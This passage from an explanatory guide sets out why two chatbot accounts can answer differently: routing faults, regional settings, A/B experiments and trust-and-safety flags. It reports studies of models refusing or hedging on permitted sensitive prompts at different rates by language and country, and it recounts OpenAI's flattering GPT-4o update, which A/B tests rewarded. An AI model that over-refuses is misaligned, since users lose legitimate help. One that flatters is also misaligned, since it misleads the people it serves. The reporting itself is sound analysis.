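A provider can also refuse a risky message, interrupt the conversation or pass the message to a fallback model. OpenAI says it may refuse some higher-risk biology and cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 or check them further, and that this sometimes affects legitimate work. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. ChatGPT may then pause or stop the conversation so the user can review it.

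These safeguards respond to the content of a message or conversation, so they should affect two ordinary accounts similarly. They can still make a comparison between accounts misleading when a prompt is borderline. A biology teacher who asks how a toxin works might get a full answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next, just as a router might send a moderately difficult question to either of two models. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a provider has restricted an account.

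A fallback model is harder to spot than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. Before comparing two Claude accounts on a sensitive subject, a tester should check Anthropic's current help pages to see which model, if any, takes over when a safeguard blocks the selected one. It also helps to save any notice that appears with the answer. If the notice appears on only one account, the tester should repeat the prompt several times on both before concluding that the accounts differ.

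### Anthropic's routing fault

Routing can also go wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One was a routing fault. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of 1 million tokens, and these servers gave worse answers.

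The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

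Some users fared much worse than others because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Suppose 100 people send ten messages each and eight of the 1,000 messages go to a faulty server. Without stickiness, those eight would probably come from seven or eight different people, who might each ignore one odd answer. With it, all eight could come from one person, who would have good reason to think something was wrong with her account.

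The fault therefore created a lasting difference between users that was unrelated to the information Claude had about them. If an affected user's colleague had tried the same prompt, he would have had about an 84% chance of reaching a working server even in the worst hour. If he got a good answer, he might have blamed the affected user's saved memories or custom instructions for the difference, but deleting them would not have fixed the problem.

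Anthropic does not say whether the sticky routing applied to a conversation, a device or an account, so it is unclear how long the difference lasted for any one person. Its reference to follow-ups suggests that the routing was sticky at least within a conversation. If it was sticky only within a conversation, starting a new chat might have been enough to reach a working server.

The other two faults would have looked more like sampling variation. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The second came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, and sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token. Anthropic says that with the compiler fault, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

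Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations. User reports seemed contradictory because some users complained while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic deployed a routing fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platform by 16 September.

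The share of requests affected by the routing fault also depended on which company provided access to Claude. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude to businesses, and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. At the end of August, a firm that compared its Claude app with the same model on Bedrock could have correctly found the app less reliable, but that difference would not have been evidence about its employees' accounts.

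These figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them. The company also says that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. The postmortem supports users' reports of worse answers but attributes those answers to mistakes. Users could not have told from the answers alone whether the cause was a mistake or a deliberate cut in quality.

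### Finding out which model answered

The model menu shows which model the user selected, but during the safety-routing episode a different model sometimes answered. A visible reasoning trace is better evidence that a reasoning model answered. A missing trace is weaker evidence that one did not, because in mid-2026 ChatGPT always showed a trace when a user selected Thinking, but not always when Instant had switched to Thinking and the reasoning was brief.

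According to OpenAI, automatic reasoning on ChatGPT Business may count against an account's reasoning allowance even while the menu shows Instant. If the allowance falls during a test that uses only Instant, ChatGPT has probably been adding reasoning. A slow answer is weaker evidence, because a busy server can also cause a delay.

Users can ask a chatbot which model they are talking to, but the answer is not very reliable because a language model cannot inspect the server it runs on. It can name itself correctly if the provider has put the name in its instructions or trained it to give the right name. Otherwise, it may guess. OpenAI has promised that ChatGPT will name the active model, which makes a correct answer more likely there, though Turley did not explain how ChatGPT gets the information.

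Asking a chatbot which model it is can also mislead users when a service routes each message separately, because the router may send the question to a different model from the one that wrote the previous reply. Suppose someone writes about a bereavement, gets an oddly stiff reply and then asks which model is active. If ChatGPT has already switched back to the usual model, it may truthfully name that model, and the user will wrongly conclude that no switch took place.

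A tester can put the question in the same message as the test prompt if both accounts get the same wording. But the added question changes the prompt, and if Lex's unconfirmed findings are right, questions about the chatbot's nature could trigger a model switch. It's safer to run the prompt both with and without the question.

A correct model name can leave out important differences in how the server is configured. During Anthropic's routing fault, Claude could have correctly identified itself as Sonnet 4, because the problem was in the server's configuration.

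Some users read the model's name from the data that the service sends to the browser, as Lex did. This labels each answer, which is more useful than a general statement from the chatbot. But providers don't document these labels for users and can change them at any time, and two labels may refer to the same model with different instructions. If the labels differ between two accounts, the tester has good reason to investigate routing but still doesn't know what the difference means.

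In Enterprise and education workspaces, an administrator can use OpenAI's Model Test page to see which models a member can use, which is the default, and which roles or settings determine this. The administrator can then find account-level differences before a test begins. The page reports saved settings, so it doesn't show which model answered a particular message. Without a label or notice, the tester has to compare many answers statistically to detect a different model.

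## Regional settings

Two accounts on the same plan, using the same model, can get different answers because the provider places them in different countries or cities. Someone in Leeds who asks for a nearby credit union should get a different list from someone in Boise. Location can also change which features an account has, which units an answer uses and which websites the chatbot consults for a question about robot vacuums, though users have less reason to suspect location in these cases.

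### How a provider decides where an account is

The most direct clue to a user's location is the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and usually reveals its country. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use it to estimate the user's country, state or city. Users can also share their device's more precise location, but this setting is off by default.

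Claude makes a similar estimate. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, features such as web search may use the IP address to work out the user's city or region. Users can turn this off in their privacy settings on the web, or in the device settings for the mobile app and browser extension. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my team members location*, the company also infers the user's country or region from "IP address and other signals", partly to show people the features available there. It doesn't name the other signals, and users can't turn off this second use. Two Claude users in one office could therefore have the same features but get different local results if one of them has turned off location for search.

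*Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), a study from outside Google, found that Gemini's API followed the country of the network connection and ignored coordinates that the researchers supplied.

Other clues to a user's region date from when they signed up or first paid. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, a new Claude user needs a phone number from a supported location and can't change it afterwards. OpenAI doesn't let users change the number on an account either, so someone who has moved from Canada to Australia may still have a Canadian number on file. The old number probably doesn't affect Claude's answers, since Anthropic says it uses the number only for verification.

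A subscriber who moves to another country may also still be billed in the old currency. OpenAI bills web subscribers in a currency based on their country, and an active subscription keeps its currency until the user cancels and subscribes again. People who subscribe in the phone app pay through Apple or Google instead. App stores also differ by country, and Anthropic has told people who can't find the Claude app in theirs that they may be in an unsupported region. An employer may also have chosen a country for storing its workspace's data, and its staff may work elsewhere.

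These clues can point to different countries at once, and which one matters depends on the feature. For example, a user with an OpenAI prepaid wallet may still see a balance in dollars but be unable to spend it because of their location, their billing currency or the type of purchase.

### What a region changes

Some features are available only in certain countries. ChatGPT can search for open restaurant tables, but in late 2026 OpenAI offered bookings through Resy only in the United States and through Yelp only in the United States and Canada, while OpenTable worked worldwide. The feature also required a consumer plan and either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Luna. A Plus subscriber in New York could therefore see a Resy table that a Plus subscriber in London, or a New York colleague on a Business plan, could not.

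Local law can delay a feature or change its rules. OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026 but planned to start some weeks later in the EU because of "regional requirements", according to Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026). In the meantime, accounts in Paris and New York may have had different safeguards.

The effect of national laws on the answers themselves is harder to determine. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested whether models' outputs reflect laws against criticising leaders and governments by requesting critical flyers and poems. Models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board left open whether the companies intended this. If a model refuses because of the government it has been asked to criticise,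 users in Oslo and Bangkok would get the same refusal, so the finding wouldn't explain a difference between their accounts.

A service can also pass the user's location to the model or its search tool. If someone in San Francisco asks ChatGPT for good restaurants nearby, it may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". A saved memory can have the same effect. In OpenAI's example, a user has told ChatGPT that she is vegan and lives in San Francisco, so it may search for vegan restaurants there. A city in an answer may therefore come from the provider's estimate of the user's location or from a saved memory.

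Location can matter even without a search. Duck.ai, which offers several companies' models, passes on the date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units, according to DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?*. Duck.ai guesses the user's region from their IP address. A recipe might therefore give the oven temperature in Celsius for one person and Fahrenheit for another.

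People in different countries often write in different languages, which can also affect the answer. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, tested 15 models on sensitive statements in 13 languages. They counted an answer as moderated if the model refused, dodged the question or buried its reply in warnings. Models moderated 33.8% of the prompts in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. The researchers suspect that the models were more cautious in Zulu because they had seen little of it in training.

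These figures concern the language of the prompt. The researchers used APIs and models on their own servers, without an app interface, so the study can't show whether switching an app's interface to German changes the answer to an English prompt. A provider could pass the interface language to the model, so it makes sense to match that setting on both accounts.

### Identical prompts from different places

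Chen and Koudas wrote 300 questions in English to try to separate the effect of location from ordinary variation. A hundred asked for something nearby, such as a plumber. Another hundred had answers that depend on location, such as the sales tax on a car. The rest, such as "best robot vacuum", should have had the same answer anywhere.

In October 2026 the researchers sent the questions to ChatGPT's API while declaring one of 19 cities as the user's location, and again with no location. They also sent them to ChatGPT and Gemini without a declared location, from their own connection in Canada and through VPN servers in New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. A VPN, or virtual private network, passes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites receive that server's address instead of the user's. The researchers sent every question twice in each setting and collected 31,200 answers.

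The overlap between two answers is the number of websites cited in both divided by the number cited in at least one. Suppose two identical requests from Boise cite five websites each and have three in common. Their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. If a request from Boise and one from Miami also cite five each but have only one in common, their overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. The localization index is the same-city overlap minus the different-city overlap, here 0.32, averaged over many questions. An index of zero means that changing the location made no more difference than repeating the request.

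| What differed between the requests | Something nearby | Answer depends on place | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: declared city, both in the US | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT: declared city, in different countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT: country of the network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini: country of the network | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The last figure for Gemini matters most for comparing accounts, because the country changed the sources even for questions unrelated to place. Two Gemini users in different countries therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a neutral question. The effect seems to disappear within one country, since Gemini's index between New York and Los Angeles was 0.00.

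ChatGPT added the declared city to all its searches for something nearby, and its search system also favoured local sources on its own. When a user in Boise asked about planting tomatoes, for example, ChatGPT cited Oregon State University's gardening advice. The index was 0.17 even when neither answer's search queries named the city, so a tester can't rule out an effect of location just because the queries don't mention one.

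When ChatGPT had no declared location, it asked for a ZIP code or city in response to 63% of the questions about something nearby, compared with 4% when it had one. If one account lists plumbers and the other asks where the user lives, a tester should check the location settings before attributing the difference to memory.

The audit found that the network didn't affect ChatGPT's results, whereas OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses the IP address. Both can be true, because the app presumably estimates a location from the IP address and gives it to the search tool, while a programmer using the API has to supply one. The finding therefore can't be assumed to hold for the app, where a VPN may well change the results. Chen and Koudas mostly tested small models, but in a check on 60 of the questions, a full-size ChatGPT model adapted to location at least as strongly as the small models did.

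The evidence that location changes refusals is weaker. In the study of 13 languages, Lipphardt and colleagues also sent prompts through VPN servers in 12 countries. Models moderated 33.0% of the prompts sent from Russia, compared with an average of 29.8%. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku was available from Russia, while OpenAI's and Google's models were not. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated more than any other model in the study, and GPT-4.1 moderated the least, so Russia's high figure may largely reflect which models were available there.

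Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of prompts about German politics from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. These gaps are big, but the researchers did not repeat their prompts to measure sampling variation. They sent ten fixed statements on each topic from every country and drew up to ten more at random, so the prompts may not have been identical across countries. They also ran Qwen 2.5 on their own server, told it where the user was, and found no significant change in how often it moderated its answers.

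*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the same team's other 2026 study, compared website and API answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. The researchers sent 100 sensitive statements to each chatbot both ways, all from California during one week in October 2025. GPT-4o classed 18% of each chatbot's website answers as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. Its judgements agreed only slightly with those of human annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, API audits may understate how often the apps refuse, so comparing an app in Berlin with API calls from Delhi wouldn't isolate the effect of region.

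### One traveller and two residents

Suppose a woman from Toronto is in Sydney for work. She asks ChatGPT for a dentist nearby and gets a list of practices in Toronto. A friend in Toronto and a colleague who lives in Sydney send the same prompt, and each gets dentists in their own city.

Neither her friend's account nor her colleague's is a clean control, because her friend's probably matches hers in billing currency and phone number country, while her colleague's connection resembles hers. The table shows which location each clue would indicate for the traveller.

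| Clue | Points to | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Sydney, unless she uses a VPN | Local search results |
| Device location, if shared | Sydney | More precise local results |
| Billing currency | Canada | Price and payment options |
| Phone number | Canada | Verification |
| Saved memory of her home city | Toronto | Search queries |

Her list matches her friend's, which suggests that the cause is tied to her account. The most likely account-related cause is the saved memory, because OpenAI says that memories can shape search queries. She can check by repeating the prompt in a temporary chat that leaves out her memories. If she gets dentists in Sydney, the memory was probably the cause. If she still gets dentists in Toronto, her work laptop may be connecting through a company VPN in Canada, in which case ChatGPT is using her network address after all.

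Browser data saved during a trip can also affect access afterwards. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, someone who connects from an unsupported country may still see an unsupported-country error after going home. OpenAI recommends clearing the browser's cache and cookies or trying another browser. The traveller might think that the provider has restricted her account, even though it would work on a different laptop.

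### Why a VPN can add a difference

Using a VPN to put two accounts in the same country can make them less alike. According to OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’*, a login from an unexpected location or device can trigger an alert, which may affect access to some features. If the restrictions persist, OpenAI recommends turning off any VPN or proxy and using one trusted device and network. A tester who uses a VPN to move only the control account to another country could therefore be comparing an ordinary account with a restricted one.

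A VPN also changes only the network address. The phone number, billing currency and saved memories stay the same, and a phone that shares its location still reports the real city. The VPN server may not be where its operator claims, so Lipphardt and colleagues checked each one against a database of IP addresses. The choice of VPN within a country may matter too. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) examines this by requesting the same web addresses through different VPNs in the same country and comparing which servers the requests reach.

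The risks are greater if the VPN makes a user appear to be in an unsupported country. OpenAI may block or suspend accounts that connect from such a country, and Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

Connecting through a proxy does not always lead to a ban. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts through proxy servers in the United States, and TikTok banned none of them. But those accounts belonged to the experiment and probably had no history of logins from elsewhere. A personal account that has connected from Manchester for two years and suddenly appears in Chicago may be treated differently. A chatbot provider could also restrict a feature without banning the account.

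It is usually better to find a control account whose owner lives in the same city, and for both people to use their own devices on their ordinary connections. Signing in to a friend's account from the tester's laptop is a poor substitute, since OpenAI warns that sharing an account can also trigger alerts. If the fault concerns local search results, both people can instead name the same city in the prompt, though this won't give either of them a feature their region lacks. If a VPN is unavoidable, both accounts should connect through the same server. The tester should first run the prompts without the VPN and then check each account for alerts.

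## Staged rollouts and A/B experiments

Two people in the same city, with the same plan and the same model selected, can get different answers because the provider is partway through changing its chatbot. In a staged rollout, the provider releases a change to a growing share of accounts. In an A/B experiment, it assigns accounts at random to different versions, called arms, and compares the results. The change may be a new model, a rewritten system prompt or only a different button colour. Account owners can tell a tester their plan and country, but they usually don't know which experiments their account is in.

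### How a platform assigns an account

Companies that run many experiments use software to decide which version each user gets. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* explains how one such platform, which OpenAI uses, does this. Statsig generates a salt for each experiment, a value unique to that experiment. It runs the salt and an account identifier together through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a very large number. The remainder after dividing that number by 10,000 is the account's bucket, and each version in the experiment covers a range of buckets.

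Suppose a provider wants to find out whether people prefer shorter answers. It gives shorter answers to users in buckets 0 to 4,999 and changes nothing for the rest. Ana's identifier and the salt produce a number ending in 4417, so she is in bucket 4,417 and gets shorter answers. The number for her colleague Ben ends in 8052, so his answers don't change.

Ana will get shorter answers whenever she uses the chatbot, on her phone or laptop, because the same identifier and salt always produce the same number. Deleting her saved memories doesn't change the identifier or the salt. If she opens a second account, it will have a new identifier and an even chance of being assigned to the other arm.

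Ana's arm in this experiment doesn't predict her arm in the next one, because the next experiment has a different salt and assigns her an unrelated bucket. Spotify uses a similar method and notes that changing the salt reshuffles every user. Optimizely's *How bucketing works in Full Stack*, which covers an older product, describes hashing the user's identifier with the experiment's key. Statsig, however, lets a project's administrators copy a salt so that related experiments reuse the same groups, in which case Ana and Ben could differ in all of them.

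Ana doesn't notice any of this, because the check takes less than a millisecond and a short answer looks like any other. Statsig recalculates the bucket each time instead of consulting a stored list of who is in which arm. It does record which users have seen each version, so that the company can compare the results.

Other rules can override the bucket assignment. A company can place particular accounts in an arm by hand, exclude people in one experiment from another, or limit an experiment to users with certain attributes. If the subscription plan is one of those attributes, someone who upgrades partway through may leave the experiment and assume that the better plan itself changed her answers.

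A company can also hash an organisation's identifier instead of a person's, which puts everyone in a workspace in the same arm. Ana's colleagues would then get short answers too, so comparing her account with a control account from the same workspace would not reveal the experiment. Her personal account might behave differently.

### OpenAI's purchase of Statsig

OpenAI was already using Statsig when it announced in September 2025 that it was buying the company. OpenAI wrote in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that the platform had "played a central role" in how OpenAI releases products. The price was $1.1 billion, according to MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers*.

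In May 2026 the analytics company Amplitude took on Statsig's brand and customers (Skates, *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership*), while the original team stayed at OpenAI. MarketBeat's *Amplitude Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that Skates, Amplitude's chief executive, told investors OpenAI would continue to run Statsig's technology internally. According to Mint's *Meet Vijaye Raji*, Statsig's founder has joined Amplitude's board while working at OpenAI.

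Statsig's documentation is therefore a reasonable guide to how ChatGPT assigns accounts, but OpenAI may have modified its version of the platform. The documentation also covers only what the platform can do, not which settings OpenAI has chosen.

### Rollouts, experiments and holdouts

In a rollout, the provider has usually decided to release the change and raises the share of accounts as it gains confidence. Accounts that already have the change keep it. In an example from Datadog, which sells similar software, a rollout grows from 30% to 50% without removing anyone from the original group. If a company using Statsig cuts a rollout from 50% to zero and later restores it to 50%, the same half of users get the change again, as long as the company reuses the same rule. Someone who had a faulty feature before it was withdrawn could therefore be among the first to get it again.

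An experiment is less predictable for the user because the provider may keep either version or drop both. Ana's answers could become long again when the experiment ends.

Providers can also withhold a whole set of changes from some accounts to measure the combined effect. Statsig calls this group a holdout and gives its members the default values. A person in a holdout might miss six months of small improvements that a friend on the same plan has received.

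| | Usual purpose | Share of accounts | How a difference between two accounts ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Release a change safely | Grows, usually to 100% | The account without the change gets it |
| A/B experiment | Compare versions | Usually fixed | The provider chooses one version for everyone |
| Holdout | Measure many changes together | Usually small and fixed | The provider gives the group the changes |

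Providers often announce rollouts, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2, but they have less reason to announce experiments, since people who know they are in one may behave differently. Rollouts also need not be random. When a provider delays a feature by country, two accounts in the same country should both have it or both lack it.

### How often two accounts differ

If a share p of accounts has a change, two randomly chosen accounts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), because either one could be the account that has it. This is the same formula as for two requests reaching different models.

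| Share of accounts with the change | Probability that two accounts differ |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% |

A comparison of two accounts is therefore most likely to go wrong in the middle of a rollout, but several small experiments together can also make a difference likely. If ten independent experiments each cover 10% of accounts, the probability that two accounts match in all ten is 0.82^10, or about 14%, so the probability that they differ in at least one is about 86%.

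Most of these differences may have no effect on the answer being tested. A provider might be testing a new sidebar, a reminder to subscribe and the wording of an error message, none of which should change how the chatbot explains a tax rule. If only one of the ten experiments affects the answer, the probability of a relevant difference falls back to 18%. If two do, it is 33%. Outsiders don't know how many experiments a provider is running or what share of them affect answers, so these figures only illustrate how the probability grows as more experiments affect the answer.

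The calculation also assumes that the experiments are independent, which isn't true when a provider uses a holdout. Suppose a provider has released ten changes to everyone except a holdout group of 5% of accounts. Two random accounts have only a 9.5% chance of differing, but if they do, they differ in all ten changes.

Usually, though, a tester starts with an account that already has a fault, rather than with two random accounts. If the fault comes from a change that has reached a share p of accounts, a randomly chosen control account will lack the change with probability 1 − p. For an experiment on 2% of accounts, that probability is 98%, and even ten control accounts would probably all lack the change. The fault would then look unique to one user, who might well blame her saved memories even though thousands of other users were seeing the same fault.

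### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

After OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in spring 2025, it described that version's release in unusual detail. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company normally gives a promising new model to a small number of users before launch and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the chatbot.

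Users who tried the new GPT-4o in A/B tests seemed to like it, and most other evaluations looked good, so OpenAI launched it even though some of its expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company later called this the wrong decision and said its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model could easily have done well in a test that measured what they liked. The update had also added users' ratings as a training signal, which probably pushed the model further towards flattery.

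The table shows which users would have had the new model at each stage. The dates come from OpenAI, but the mix of versions during the rollout and rollback is an inference, since the company gave no percentages.

| Date in 2025 | Who had the new model |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | A small number of users in the A/B test |
| 24 and 25 April | A growing share |
| 26 and 27 April | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
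| Late on 27 April | The same, with a changed system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| 28 and 29 April | A shrinking share, as OpenAI restored the old model |

"A small number" could still have been a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, and 0.1% of that would be 500,000. If someone in the test had found the chatbot oddly flattering in mid-April and compared it with another account, that account would almost certainly have been outside the test. On 26 April the same comparison would have shown flattery on both accounts.

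OpenAI found that users' saved memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. A user who deleted her memories that weekend might therefore have seen the sycophancy ease and concluded that the memories had caused it, when they had only amplified a fault in the update.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. Its release notes also gave too little information about the changes. OpenAI promised to communicate more about later updates, including subtle ones.

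### Fixed models in the API

OpenAI treats its API differently. In June 2025, some people suspected that the company had weakened its o3 model when it cut the price. Ted Sanders, an OpenAI research manager, denied this in a comment reproduced in Willison (2025) and said the company never silently changed models in the API. The one exception he gave was chatgpt-4o-latest, which was supposed to change.

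An OpenAI employee wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that the company might change a tool, update a system prompt, adjust the default thinking time or run an A/B test in ChatGPT and Codex. The employee said that OpenAI tries to record changes in public logs but doesn't list every small one, and that a model in the API stays the same over time, apart from bugs and small variations caused by the hardware. The employee also denied that OpenAI lowers quality at certain times of day or deliberately weakens models after launch.

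These statements come from OpenAI's own staff, and outsiders can't fully check them. If the statements are right, a tester can use a fixed API model to see whether a question has become harder for the model itself. But an API call bypasses the chat product, so it can't stand in for an account in the other arm of a ChatGPT experiment.

The name in ChatGPT's model menu identifies the model version less reliably than a fixed name in the API. In another Hacker News comment, from the second half of 2026, an OpenAI employee said that the company sometimes updates a model in ChatGPT without renaming it, citing a recent update to GPT-5.6 Sol. While such an update is rolling out, two accounts could both show "GPT-5.6 Sol" but use different versions.

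### Anthropic's product experiments in 2026

In March 2026 a developer noticed that Claude Code's plan mode, in which the tool outlines its approach before writing any code, had begun to produce much worse plans. The outlines had shrunk to terse lists. The developer found the name of an experiment in the program's files. The experiment had four variants that progressively shortened the plans, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*.

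A Claude Code engineer confirmed the experiment in a public discussion. It covered thousands of users, and the developer was in the strictest arm, which limited plans to 40 lines. Anthropic wanted to see whether shorter plans would help people stay within their usage limits without making the results worse. If the four arms were equal in size, two randomly chosen participants would have had a 75% chance of being in different arms. A colleague outside the experiment would have seen full plans. The developer could have spent days rewriting custom instructions that had nothing to do with the problem.

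In another experiment, in April, Claude Code disappeared from the list of features for the $20 Pro plan on Anthropic's website. After complaints spread, Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, said the company was running a test on about 2% of new individual subscribers and that existing ones were unaffected. Willison doubted the figure because everyone he had talked to could see the new price list. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also removed the Pro plan from the title of a support page. It may be that only the 2% would lose the feature, while everyone saw the same public pages, but Anthropic didn't explain.

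A new account is an appealing control because it has no memories, but it isn't necessarily a neutral version of the product. If an experiment includes only new subscribers, the new account can enter it and the old one can't.

Changes can also produce a similar pattern without random assignment. In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for six weeks about falling quality, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that their symptoms varied widely. Anthropic traced the problems to three causes: a change to the default reasoning effort, a bug that made Claude lose track of why it had taken earlier steps, and a system prompt instruction to write less. The API was unaffected.

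Anthropic said each change had affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule". The bug, fixed on 10 April, arose when people returned to old sessions. The instruction to write less lasted only from 16 to 20 April, but it also affected Opus 4.7, which the bug did not. Two users could easily have disagreed about whether anything was wrong, depending on the date, the model and whether they had resumed an old session.

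Anthropic's engineers started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. An unrelated internal experiment running at the same time made the bug harder to reproduce. A user with two accounts and no access to the server has much less information.

### Unconfirmed reports from users

*Why my ChatGPT Web UI still on old version* describes two ChatGPT Plus accounts that a subscriber compared in spring 2026 on the same computer, browser and network. One account had an older layout, with a different label for the thinking mode and no section for custom chatbots. The user suspected that this account was in an outdated rollout group and worried that it might also be getting the wrong model. Forum staff said the difference might be specific to the account and that support could check whether a rollout explained it, but they never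 gave a cause in public.

This comparison was careful by the standards of such reports, and a rollout or an experiment is a plausible explanation. But the user showed only that the interfaces differed. GPT-5.5 also appeared in the menu after the user cleared the browser's cookies and signed in again, so old browser data may have caused at least part of the problem.

The thread *CustomGPT behaves completly different on different plus accounts* provides weaker evidence of a hidden difference. Another user there said a custom chatbot kept to a PDF on a Plus account but gave false information from elsewhere on a free one. The different plans could explain this without any experiment.

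In June 2026 some subscribers who had selected GPT-5.5 Pro guessed that OpenAI was testing an unannounced model, GPT-5.6 Pro, on them. Digital Today reported that they were getting better web designs and 3D games, and that tasks that used to take about ten minutes now took between 20 minutes and more than an hour. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time of the report.

The guess had some basis, since OpenAI does test new models on small groups of users before launch. But longer thinking time or busy servers could also have caused the delays, and people who got an impressive game were more likely to post about it than people who noticed nothing. OpenAI later released a GPT-5.6 family, but that doesn't prove it had secretly tested those models on these accounts.

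### What outsiders can see of an experiment

Researchers once had an easier way to study experiments on websites. Reisman's *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* describes a crawl by Princeton researchers in January 2016 that found 3,306 sites using Optimizely. Optimizely's script ran in each visitor's browser and included details of the site's experiments and their audiences, so anyone who opened the script could learn about experiments that ordinary visitors didn't know they were in.

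Chatbot testers generally can't do this, because the provider chooses the model and assembles the system prompt on its own servers. Even when an app uses Statsig in the browser, Statsig's servers work out the assignments. The browser may receive the results for one account, but a tester still wouldn't know the rules, the share of accounts in each group or what each name means. Claude Code was an exception because it runs on the user's computer, where the developer could search the program's files.

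Testers can still look for indirect signs by comparing the menus, labels and available tools on both accounts. They should reload the chatbot on each account first, since a tab that has been open for days may be using old settings. A difference in layout suggests that the accounts are in different groups for at least one rollout or experiment, though it may not affect the answers. The provider's release notes may show whether a relevant rollout is under way.

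It also helps to save the answers and repeat the same prompts on both accounts a few weeks later. If Ana's and Ben's answers are now equally long and neither has changed a setting or deleted a memory, the provider has probably finished a rollout or ended an experiment. If the gap remains, a long experiment or a holdout could still explain it, so the tester can't yet attribute the gap to Ana's memories.

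## Trust-and-safety flags on accounts

Trust-and-safety flags depend on the particular user, unlike experiments, which providers usually assign without regard to users' behavior. Providers flag an account based on a classifier, a review or a verification, and the flag tightens or loosens what the account may do. A flag might make ChatGPT refuse one person a violent role-play that it would continue with another. It might also let Claude help an approved security tester write an attack that it would refuse to write for most people.

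The table groups flags by source and by which way they work. A classifier here is a program that sorts messages or accounts into categories, such as likely adults and likely minors.

| Origin | Tightens | Loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Teen protections after an age estimate; a less capable model after suspected hacking | Adult access after a later estimate |
| Human reviewer | A restriction or ban | Access restored on appeal |
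| Sign-in security | Fewer features after an unusual login | None documented |
| Identity check | Teen protections stay on if an ID shows a minor | Adult access; permission for advanced security work |

### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considered the account's age, the times of day when the user was active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. By late 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed the general topics a user talks about. Neither document states how much weight each signal has or how often the model mistakes an adult for a teenager.

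When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer experience. This could affect tests that use a new account as a control. Because the new account has no history, the model has little evidence of the user's age, and an adult might get stricter answers there than on the account being investigated.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of the chatbot, available since August 2026, for people who say they are between 13 and 17 and people the system estimates to be under 18. This version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It should also avoid romantic language with these users and not imply that it has feelings. They get reminders to take breaks, and they see no ads.

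If a user seems to be taking a shortcut on a school assignment, the teen version of ChatGPT can also redirect them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving the solution.

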